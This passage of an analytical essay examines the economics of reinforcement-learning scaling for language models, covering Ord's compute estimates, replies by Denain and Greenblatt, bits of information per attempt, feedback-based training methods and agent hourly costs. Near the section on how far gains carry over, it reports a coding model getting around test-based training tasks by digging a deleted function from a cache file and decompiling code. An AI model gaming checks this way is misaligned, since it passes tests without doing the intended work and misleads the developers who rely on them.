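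Whether more RL is worth buying in the third row depends on how many customers the developer has. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million and the developer expects to spend $300 million on running the model. Tripling the length of every answer would add $600 million, while raising RL from $1 million to $10 million would give the same gain for $9 million. Once RL costs $100 million, as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase adds $900 million, and longer answers become the cheaper option. But a developer with more customers and a running bill of $1 billion would have to add $2 billion for longer answers, so RL would still be cheaper.

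Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up is no longer nearly free. Ord fairly calls this "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling", though a company with enough users might sensibly go well past that point. In his October 2025 essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the paper a month later, he raised this to "another jump or two", from 10 or 100 times as much.

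### How close developers were to parity

How long RL can grow without adding much to total training compute depends on how far below pretraining it started, and companies have published little about that. DeepSeek is the main exception. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of chip time on RL for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, which was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining, and cost about $1 million. RL could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining on the lower figure, but only fivefold on the higher one.

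Other published examples are lower still. Epoch AI puts the RL compute for one of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models at under 1% of pretraining compute, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 0.01%. But both companies had first trained their models on chains of thought written by other reasoning models, so they got part of the benefit of someone else's RL. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier developer needs. Amodei's remarks of January 2025 are a better guide. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

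OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the compute. Epoch AI calculated that if such increases continued, RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four, and the full 10,000-fold increase would take more than six and a half years instead of 16 months.

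xAI appears to have reached parity first. In its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, the company showed a bar chart of the compute behind successive Grok models, with pretraining in white and RL in orange, and for Grok 4 the two were about equal. Ord relies on this chart for his claim that the cheap period was ending. It is a slide from a product launch, but it does fit Epoch AI's timetable.

Epoch AI points out obstacles that the arithmetic leaves out. RL needs a large and varied supply of difficult problems with checkable answers, and developers may run short of them. Developers also have to run many experiments to find which problems and rewards work, and these might cost far more than the final training run. But better data and methods may have produced most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

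### Denain's reply

In his February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI complained that the o1 charts lack numbers and have few data points. He added that scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. The labelled copy of the charts supplies the missing numbers, at least for relative amounts, but the data points are still few.

More importantly, he argues that the slope of the RL line can change. He cites a chart by Khatri and colleagues that compares several RL methods. Their own recipe gains more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o3, RL now scales as well as inference did on the o1 chart. The 10,000x increase in compute then falls to 100x, and the 1,000,000x increase to 1,000x. Denain cautions that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they show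 only that the choice of method can make a large difference.

He also thinks that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying RL to new domains rather than pushing mathematics and programming as far as possible. The AIME doesn't measure what a model has learned about, say, using a spreadsheet, so this is a fair objection to using it as the measure of gains from RL. But it doesn't reduce the resources RL needs, because each new domain requires its own problems and compute.

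Denain notes in a footnote that returns to inference may be even better than Ord's figures indicate, because those figures mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods such as taking the best of many attempts. If so, the gap between RL and inference is wider than the o1 charts suggest, which supports Ord's argument.

### A published scaling law

The study that Denain cites is the largest public experiment on how RL scales. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how many they solved out of 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. They then fitted this curve to the results:

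R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R is the share of problems the model solves. R0 is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, because M / C is then 1 and the fraction's denominator is 2. B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

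The researchers' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion weights. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it correctly predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, also fitted the first half but predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The fitted value of B for that run was 1.70, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute. At ten times the midpoint compute, the model has made 98% of its gain, and further training adds almost nothing. These are shares of the gain available to one small model, so they are not comparable with AIME scores, but a factor of five is still far smaller than a factor of 10,000.

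Both numbers could be right. Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 problems, with a fixed limit on answer length. OpenAI has not described how it trained o1, but a developer can add new problems, allow longer answers or start from a better model as it uses more compute. Each change starts a new S-curve with a higher ceiling, and a series of short S-curves can look like one long straight line. If o1 was trained this way, the slope on OpenAI's charts would depend on how OpenAI enlarged its training, and it could differ for another company or for OpenAI a year later.

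Several of Khatri and colleagues' findings support this reading. The ceiling differs between recipes, and methods that lead at small budgets can fall behind at large ones. In one early recipe, they raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. Otherwise, the chips that write the answers and the chips that update the weights compute slightly different probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to such differences. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute.

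Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also raised the performance ceiling, although progress was slower at first. This is good evidence for Ord's broader claim that some of RL's gains are available only to a developer who will also pay for longer answers.

### Whether the slope is fixed

Studies published in 2026 mostly find that RL returns are logarithmic for a while. Meta reported in April that its Muse Spark model's improvement during RL followed a straight line on a logarithmic axis. This shows a frontier company getting smooth returns, but Meta measured them in training steps and on its training problems, so they can't be used to work out how much inference compute a given amount of RL compute replaces.

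*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a straight line fitted to early training predicts later results. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming. A straight line and an S-curve both fitted the first 200 steps of each run almost perfectly. When the researchers continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve had predicted. Predictions held up well on mathematics tests but were less reliable on programming and planning.

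Cheng and colleagues also explain why a straight line and an S-curve look alike at first. In their simplified model, RL only changes how often a language model chooses each of a fixed set of strategies. A straight line then matches the S-curve with an error below 1% while the chance of choosing a sound strategy rises by up to 30 points. The RL line on the o1 chart covers 33 points of accuracy, and a curve about to flatten could easily look straight over that range. Ord does assume an S-curve, but one that rises to 100%, and Khatri and colleagues' model levelled off at 65%.

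Outside language models, the case for a general law is weaker still. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents on an Elo scale, as in chess, by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and this rule predicted results well at up to 100 times the compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute would win about four levels in five. But the raw game scores did not follow such a rule, and the best model size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute. The researchers concluded that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments.

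The most direct evidence against a fixed slope comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. This setup made it practical to try 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For any one model, each tenfold increase in RL added about the same number of points, but that number rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. A billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

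If this holds at the frontier, the slope Ord measured describes RL on the base models OpenAI had in 2024, and better pretraining would make each unit of RL compute produce a larger gain. It would also change the calculation of how much compute a gain takes, which holds pretraining fixed while RL grows. Shen and colleagues found it best to increase both as the budget grew. For their smallest model in this test, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32%. They expect the share to keep rising, so the result does not show whether splitting compute equally between the two gives too much to RL in a frontier model. Their largest projected budget was 10^21 FLOP, about 1/100,000 of a frontier training run.

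The value of RL also depends on how much inference compute the developer would use anyway. Shen and colleagues found that RL steadily raised the chance of solving a chess puzzle on a single attempt. For all but the smallest models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute for raising that chance. Cheng and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts and found that, on most of their mathematics tests, RL improved the model's success with one attempt but reduced it with 1,024. On one puzzle that the original model rarely solved in a single attempt, RL raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

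They suggest that RL makes a model use the strategies that worked in training more often and others less. In a sample of 240 questions, their mathematics model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question after RL, down from 3.2 before. Such a model reaches its most likely solution in fewer attempts, so further attempts help it less. The rule that ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as three times the tokens may therefore hold only at modest levels of inference. A developer who can run a thousand attempts and check them with a program might gain nothing from more RL, or even get worse results.

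## Why learning from rewards yields little information per unit of compute

Ord estimated from charts that RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, but the charts don't show why the returns from RL are poor. A few weeks earlier, in a September 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he had suggested that a model in RL receives very little information for each token it processes, and even less per token as its tasks get longer. If this is the main cause, it should affect every company that trains models on long tasks.

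### Bits per token

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, a model gains information by seeing the correct next token. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's had about 100,000. Picking one token from a list that long takes about 16 yes-or-no questions, so an untrained model gains about 16 bits per token. Once it has learned how common each token is, it gains about 11. A model trained on trillions of tokens can predict much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, GPT-4's trillion weights can hold about 30 trillion bits, or 3 for each of its ten trillion training tokens.

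An RL attempt with a pass-or-fail check yields at most one bit of information, and the model has to write its whole chain of thought to get it. The attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds nine times in ten, a pass is mostly expected, and the average attempt yields about 0.47 bits. The average falls to 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 99 times in 100, and it is just as low when the model succeeds only once in 100.

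The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem. An RL attempt of that length supplies at most one bit of information, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would supply about 36,000 bits. Agentic tasks yield even less information per token because the attempts are longer. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on the METR tasks where it succeeded half the time, which take a person about an hour and a half.

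| Tokens in one attempt | Bits from as much pretraining text | Bits from one pass-or-fail result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | at most 1 | 3,000x |
| 12,000 | 36,000 | at most 1 | 36,000x |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | at most 1 | 3,000,000x |

Ord gives the range as 1,000x to 1,000,000x. He doesn't derive the lower end, but the first and last rows give exactly his range if a token of text carries one bit instead of three. The comparison also understates RL's disadvantage because it counts tokens, not compute. A model can process existing text many tokens at once, but it has to write its own text one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently.

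Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company, gives another estimate of the gap, about 1,000x for attempts thousands of tokens long. It also calculates that R1-Zero's entire RL run consisted of 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, that is about 660 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. The company's researchers also froze a model's weights and used RL on mathematics problems to train only a small add-on. The run could supply at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest add-on, with 3 million adjustable numbers, learned as well as a model whose weights were all free to change. This result is expected if RL delivers little information, but it doesn't show that more information would have made the model better.

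### What one bit is worth

The main weakness of Ord's argument, which he acknowledges, is that it counts all bits of information equally. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of the text on the internet is worth little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author at first agreed with Ord, bases a reply on this point. Pretraining supplies many bits about the wrong objective, since it matters little whether a model can predict a particular word in the middle of a solution. RL supplies far fewer bits, but they all concern whether the solution works. The post's best evidence is a comparison that holds the data fixed. Training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts works less well in practice than RL, even though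 it supplies thousands of bits per attempt and RL supplies one. The author presents the explanation as speculative and gives no figures for the comparison.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on school word problems by changing only 13 numbers, or 208 bits in all. RL raised its score from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88% on that test. The average over six mathematics tests, which is a safer guide, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL changed 13 numbers and to 55.2% when it could change all the weights. About two-thirds of the improvement from RL on all the weights therefore fits into 208 bits.

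A gain that small in bits probably means the model could almost do the task already. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The blog post similarly argues that RL can make only small, very precise changes to a model and could never teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the target task, so that it succeeds often enough for RL to begin. On this view, Ord's arithmetic matters mainly for abilities that pretraining has not come close to producing.

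### How longer attempts could halve the slope

A low rate of information doesn't by itself explain why the RL line is shallow. The information per token must also keep falling as training continues. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to deliver the same information, its line would sit four orders of magnitude further to the right on a logarithmic chart, with the same slope. A reader made this objection in the comments on Ord's October 2025 essay, and Ord agreed that his theory did not quite have the right form to explain his measurement.

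If attempts get longer as training proceeds, each unit of compute would yield less information. In DeepSeek's published run, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. Because each step takes more compute than the last, total compute grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With one attempt per step, 8,000 steps take about 36 million tokens. If answers kept growing at the same rate, 80,000 steps would take about 3.2 billion, or 90 times as many. So 100 times the compute would yield only about ten times the steps, and about ten times the bits of information.

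Suppose that every tenfold increase in steps adds 10 points to a test score. If attempts stayed the same length, 100 times the compute would allow 100 times the steps and add 20 points. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, the same compute allows only 10 times the steps and adds 10 points. In general, if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is divided by k + 1.

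The calculation assumes that gains depend on the logarithm of the number of steps. It also assumes that attempts keep getting longer at the same rate, which would make them more than 80,000 tokens long by step 80,000, and that solving a long, hard problem teaches the model no more than solving a short one. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because developers accept longer attempts in order to solve harder problems.

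Even with these assumptions, the argument explains only part of the gap Ord describes. By his figure, RL must increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, so RL's line is only a third as steep. Lengthening accounts for a factor of two in that threefold difference. The commenter expected the eventual gap to be smaller, with RL needing 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining instead of three times as many.

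That guess rests partly on the fact that developers can change some of the causes. They can limit the length of attempts, although Khatri and colleagues found that a higher limit eventually gave better results. They can also keep the success rate away from 100%, where each result carries almost no information. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 announcement from the programming-tool company Cursor, reports that when its coding model began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones during the run. When RL was a tiny expense, buying more compute was easier than writing better problems. As the compute bill grows, better problems become the cheaper way to improve, and the slope might recover somewhat.

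### Signals richer than pass or fail

Partial credit is the simplest way to get more than one bit from an attempt. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. For a 12,000-token attempt, that cuts the gap with pretraining from 36,000x to about 11,000x. Finer scores could in theory carry more, but Ord doubts a model could use more than a few bits.

Written feedback can carry far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that 1,024 tokens of feedback could carry up to 17,600 bits, assuming every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. At the 3 bits per token that Ord uses for ordinary text, the same feedback would carry about 3,000 bits, and the gap for a 12,000-token attempt would shrink to about 12x. Feedback can also show where a mistake is. A pass-or-fail reward gives the same zero to solutions that failed for quite different reasons, so the model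 cannot work out where it went wrong (*STRIDE*, 2026).

The hard part is turning written feedback into changes in the weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that two methods outperformed strong baselines. One trains the model to immediately give the answer it would have given after reading feedback, and the other trains it to predict the feedback itself.

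*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. After an attempt, the model rereads its answer along with feedback, such as an error message giving the line where a program divided by zero. It now assigns lower probabilities to some of the tokens it wrote, often around the mistake. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards these revised ones. Every token gets its own correction, and this takes little extra compute because the model rereads the attempt instead of writing a new one. On a set of competitive programming problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, the standard RL method. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

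Hübotter and colleagues had trained on every problem in the set, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues checked the result in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* by training on half of the problems and testing on the other half. GRPO raised the same Qwen model's score on unseen problems by 3.7 points, while self-distillation lowered it by 2.5. Two other models showed the same pattern. Models trained with self-distillation learned the training problems faster at first but produced fewer distinct solutions to them, which suggests memorising. The fourfold saving therefore probably reflects faster learning of particular problems rather than faster improvement at programming.

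Later methods use feedback more sparingly. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses it mainly when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, because a pass-or-fail reward then gives no information. It averaged 70.3% on science questions, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. Much of that lead may come from a weak baseline, though, since Adhinarta and colleagues got 67.1% from GRPO with the same base model on what appear to be the same four subjects.

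*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) found that several self-distillation methods did far worse than plain GRPO at training agents that work in many steps, and one left models worse than before training. The paper's own method, which keeps the reward from the environment, scored 1.8 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO across three models and 2.2 points higher on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This lead disappeared when the models had first trained on worked examples. Feedback seems to help most where a model hardly ever succeeds, and pretraining-style examples can provide the same benefit.

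The kind of feedback matters too. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 versions of feedback across three sets of agent tasks and found that a correct solution alone was not enough. Observations from the environment and advice aimed at the mistake often helped, but less reliably for models with long chains of thought, whose attempts yield the least information per token.

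Grading individual steps of a solution also provides more feedback per attempt, but it normally requires training a separate grading model. *Le Critique* (2026) proposes a variation in which a helper model sees extra information, such as the reference answer, and estimates the chance of success at each point in an attempt. The reward still determines what counts as good, so a poor comment from the helper cannot pull the model towards the wrong goal. But because the helper judges unfinished attempts, it cannot use criticism of the completed answer.

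Cursor uses written hints to train a commercial model. Attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a short reminder at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the reminder. It has not published how much the hints contributed. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (September 2026) questions whether agents need such help. It attributes the apparent limits of pass-or-fail training to developers shortening the tasks, filtering out hard ones and allowing too few attempts at each. Even if that diagnosis is right, the remedy would use more compute per task, so it would do little to solve the compute problem Ord describes.

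### How far the gains carry over

Reasoning models have clearly succeeded, even though Ord estimates that RL yields little information per unit of compute. His best guess is that RL teaches a narrow skill in great depth and little else. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so Ord thinks benchmarks used to be a better guide to untested skills.

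Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of the effect. They trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen model with plain GRPO on one subject at a time, then tested it on all five. The science tests are multiple-choice, and in the tool-use test the model must make the right call to a piece of software.

| Subject of the RL training | Gain in that subject (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
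|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.5 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | +27.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | +17.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | +13.2 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +8.4 | −2.1 |

Among the sciences, about 6% of the gain carried over. Self-distillation did worse still, lowering scores in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points in four of five cases. These were short runs on a small model, and frontier developers train on many subjects at once, so the figures don't show what RL on a broad mixture would do.

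Gains from RL transfer better within a subject than between subjects. Morris and colleagues trained their Qwen model on about 8,500 hard competition problems from one collection. Training only 196 parameters raised its score on a different competition, the AMC, from 30% to 57.5%. A developer can therefore expect RL on mathematics to improve a model in most areas of mathematics, but not necessarily in biology.

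The blog post on RL's efficiency agrees that RL generalises poorly but denies that pretraining does much better. It argues that pretraining looks general only because text contains so many different tasks. If that is right, developers could get the same breadth by running RL on enough different tasks. But they would have to spend compute on each one, and the compute that improved a model in one field would help little in the next. Ord's problem would then be worse for a company that wants a generally capable model than for a company that wants one that programs well.

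Many fields also lack an automatic way to check answers. In programming, new tasks with such checks are comparatively easy to create. Cursor takes a codebase with a large set of tests, has an agent delete a feature, asks its model to rebuild it, and uses the tests to check the result. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version. Even with these tests, the model found ways to avoid the intended work. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. A pass obtained this way still supplies its bit of information, but training on it rewards the wrong skill.

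For essays or advice, developers can ask another language model to score the answers. *LLM-as-a-Coach* notes that these scores stop providing information once all of a model's answers get the top score, which is one reason it argues for written feedback. *RLP* (2025) removes the need for any checker by applying RL to ordinary text. The model writes a thought before a token of the text, and its reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the thought raised the probability of the actual next token. A thought that doubles the probability earns one bit. This works for any subject that people write about, but the model has to produce a thought for every reward, and it is again learning to predict text rather than to complete a task.

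## Whether agents cost more per hour of human work as tasks get longer

The recurring cost of long agent runs is a problem only if it is high compared with the wages of a person who could do the same job, or is growing faster than those wages.

### Cost growth against task growth

Ord measures hourly cost at a model's 50% time horizon, dividing the cost of running the agent by the hours a human would need for the same task. If running an agent costs $30 for a job that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $15, however long the agent takes.

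Suppose time horizons grow 8x a year, doubling every four months. An agent that does one-hour tasks for $10 this year can do eight-hour tasks next year. If the longer task costs $80, the cost per hour of human work is still $10. If it costs $160, because cost per task grew 16x, the hourly cost has doubled to $20. It would reach $40 after a second year and $80 after a third, and in the fourth year it would pass $120, the human rate in METR's data. If cost per task grew only 4x a year, the hourly cost would halve each year, even though each task would cost more.

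Ord found that people's guesses about which case holds varied widely. He had a historical reason to expect hourly cost to rise. While METR's horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours, the leading models' weights grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If compute per token grows in line with the weights, compute per task grew about 400 million-fold, while horizons grew only a few thousand-fold. To keep hourly cost level, better chips and software would have had to make each unit of that compute about 100,000 times cheaper over seven years, or a little over fivefold a year. The required improvement is probably smaller, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Ord accepts that researchers have found massive efficiencies, and this rough arithmetic cannot settle whether they were enough.

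### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord first hoped to divide METR's spending on each model by the model's time horizon. METR told him this would not work. Its headline horizons measure the best a model can do at any price, so METR lets each agent run until performance stops improving. It sometimes spends just enough to reach that point and sometimes many times more.

But METR had published a more useful chart with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots time horizon against spending for several agents and for human engineers, with both axes logarithmic. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The agents' curves climb steeply, then flatten.

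Ord added lines of constant hourly cost to the chart. Each is straight with a slope of 1, because ten times the money for ten times the work leaves the rate unchanged, and lines for cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model he found the line that just touches its curve, which gives the model's lowest hourly cost. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the agent can do below this point, and less than doubles it above. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in. But the return on each extra dollar starts falling somewhat earlier, and at the sweet spot it has fallen to the average return on all the dollars spent so far.

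Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If the slope stayed there, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times the spending. He admits that one-tenth is arbitrary, though it roughly matches where the plateau seems to begin. METR's headline horizons are closer to saturation points than to sweet spots.

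The table gives the hourly costs Ord read from the chart. The last column multiplies them by the length of the task.

| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 | – |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | – |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
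| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $525 |

The sweet spots differ by a factor of 100 between models, while the models' horizons differ by a factor of about 15. The cost per hour of human work also rises quickly within a single model. For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, so its horizon grew roughly with the cube root of spending.

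These prices are for attempts that fail half the time. If a company tries GPT-5 first and hands the failures to an engineer at $120 an hour, a 45-minute task costs $10 plus half of $90, or $55 on average, compared with $90 for the engineer alone. A two-hour task costs $240 for the agent plus half of the engineer's $240, or $360 on average, compared with $240 for the engineer alone. The agent therefore saves $35 on the shorter task and adds $120 to the longer one, before counting the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

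Comparing models at their sweet spots, Ord found a "weak, but clear" positive correlation between time horizon and cost, and models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. The saturation points showed a similar pattern. He concluded that unsustainable growth in inference compute drives part of METR's trend, and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind the headline horizons. A company would have to wait for the price to fall before using a newly possible ability, though Epoch AI points out that prices fall quickly after release.

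### How much the chart can show

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's, and he thought their true costs might be several times lower. If they were a third of the estimate, o3's hourly rate on 1.5-hour tasks would fall from $350 to about $117, just under the human rate. METR later published a similar chart with its evaluation of GPT-5.1 Codex, but this one counts tokens instead of dollars. It shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which supports Ord's suspicion. The correlation between horizon and cost still holds in this chart, which includes more models.

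He also had only a few models, and some of their curves jump at the very end because the agents did not submit an answer until they had almost used up their budget. This hid their earlier progress, which makes it hard to say where a plateau begins. He did not fit trend lines, calculate correlation coefficients or plot hourly cost against release date, and he asked METR to do this with its full data.

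The missing plot against release date matters most, because a correlation between models does not show a trend over time. Ord's figures include one pair of successive models from the same company, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 did 45-minute tasks at $13 an hour, so its sweet-spot rate is at most $13, compared with $40 for o3. Near their limits, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on shorter ones. By either measure, hourly cost fell by about two-thirds while the horizon grew. This comparison still holds if METR overestimated both models' prices by the same factor. Grok 4, from July 2025, had the same sweet-spot rate as Sonnet 3.5, from 2024. Two pairs are too few to establish a decline, but neither shows the rise that Ord's conclusion needs.

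His evidence is much stronger for the claim that any one model becomes expensive near its limit, as every agent on the chart does. METR's headline numbers come from that expensive end of the curve, so reaching the newest horizon costs more than the newest model's typical price.

### Larger tasks or more money for the same task

Greenblatt's post of February 2026 uses each model's Pareto frontier, the longest task it can complete at each budget, to separate agents that take on larger jobs from agents that spend more relative to human labour. He plots the budget on the horizontal axis as a share of human cost. Suppose an old model can do one-hour tasks at 1% of human cost, or $1.20 each. If a new model can do four-hour tasks at 1%, or $4.80 each, the frontier has moved straight up. But if the new model still manages only one hour at 1%, and reaches four hours by spending 50% of human cost,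 or $240, its cost is much closer to a human's. Developers can repeat the first improvement indefinitely, but the second only until agents cost as much as people.

Redwood Research illustrates both kinds of improvement with plots of what Greenblatt calls "fake data". The plots are not evidence of which kind has happened, so his view of progress in 2025 remains a suspicion.

How much an agent's hourly cost can rise before it matches a human engineer's depends heavily on the starting point on the model's cost curve. An agent at a sweet spot of $0.40 an hour could become 300 times as expensive before it matched an engineer at $120 an hour. If hourly cost doubled every year, that would take about eight years, but only a little over three from a starting point of $13. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 already cost at least as much as the engineer. Ord and Greenblatt can therefore disagree from the same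 chart about how urgent the problem is, because customers can choose to stay at the cheap end of the curve, while headline benchmark results come from more expensive points.

Greenblatt thinks that in fields where a program can easily check the work, returns may stay poor but useful for a long stretch after they start to level off. His example is an eightfold increase in compute that doubles the time horizon, which would quadruple the cost per hour of human work. GPT-5's increase in time horizon from 45 minutes to two hours came at close to this rate, or slightly worse.

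Ord replied to Redwood Research's post on the Effective Altruism Forum that some of METR's curves start more steeply than the proportional growth Greenblatt supposed, with horizons growing as the fifth power of compute or faster. At that rate, doubling the budget would make the horizon 32 times longer and cut the hourly cost to a sixteenth. He agreed that some inference scaling is fine and some is problematic, but doubted that Greenblatt had quite the right way to tell them apart. He also noted that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive, both in dollars and in dollars per hour, even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. He was not sure what to make of this.

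If a new model does better than the old one at every budget, its hourly cost at the sweet spot cannot be higher, because it does longer tasks for the money the old model spent at its own sweet spot. Its hourly cost at the saturation point can be higher, though. Suppose the old model levels off at one-hour tasks for $10, and the new one does 1.5-hour tasks for $10 but levels off at four-hour tasks for $100. The hourly cost at saturation rises from $10 to $25, yet a customer with $10 to spend is better off than before, and nobody has to spend the $100. Hourly cost at saturation is therefore a poor measure of whether agents are becoming uneconomical, though it does help explain why headline horizons might mislead.

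Greenblatt replied that METR's curves are not Pareto frontiers, because METR made them by cutting off agents partway through long runs. An agent that leaves some part of a task until its budget is nearly gone, as GPT-5 does, looks worse at low budgets than it would if it had been told to work cheaply. Ord agreed. This method probably makes cheap work look more expensive than it is. It could also produce some of the steep early slopes that Ord described, since an unfinished task counts as a failure until the agent completes it.

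### Measurements that would separate the two views

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. That is the right comparison, but METR's spending is a poor measure of cost, for the reason METR gave Ord. A result based on that spending would depend on how far past the plateau METR happened to run each model.

A better test would give agents budgets of, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of human cost, and record the longest tasks each new model completes half the time at each budget. Greenblatt is right about the source of the progress if horizons at 1% grow as quickly as the headline horizons, and Ord is right if they grow much more slowly than horizons at 100%. Greenblatt thought METR might at some point run agents at lower budgets in a way that would provide this data.

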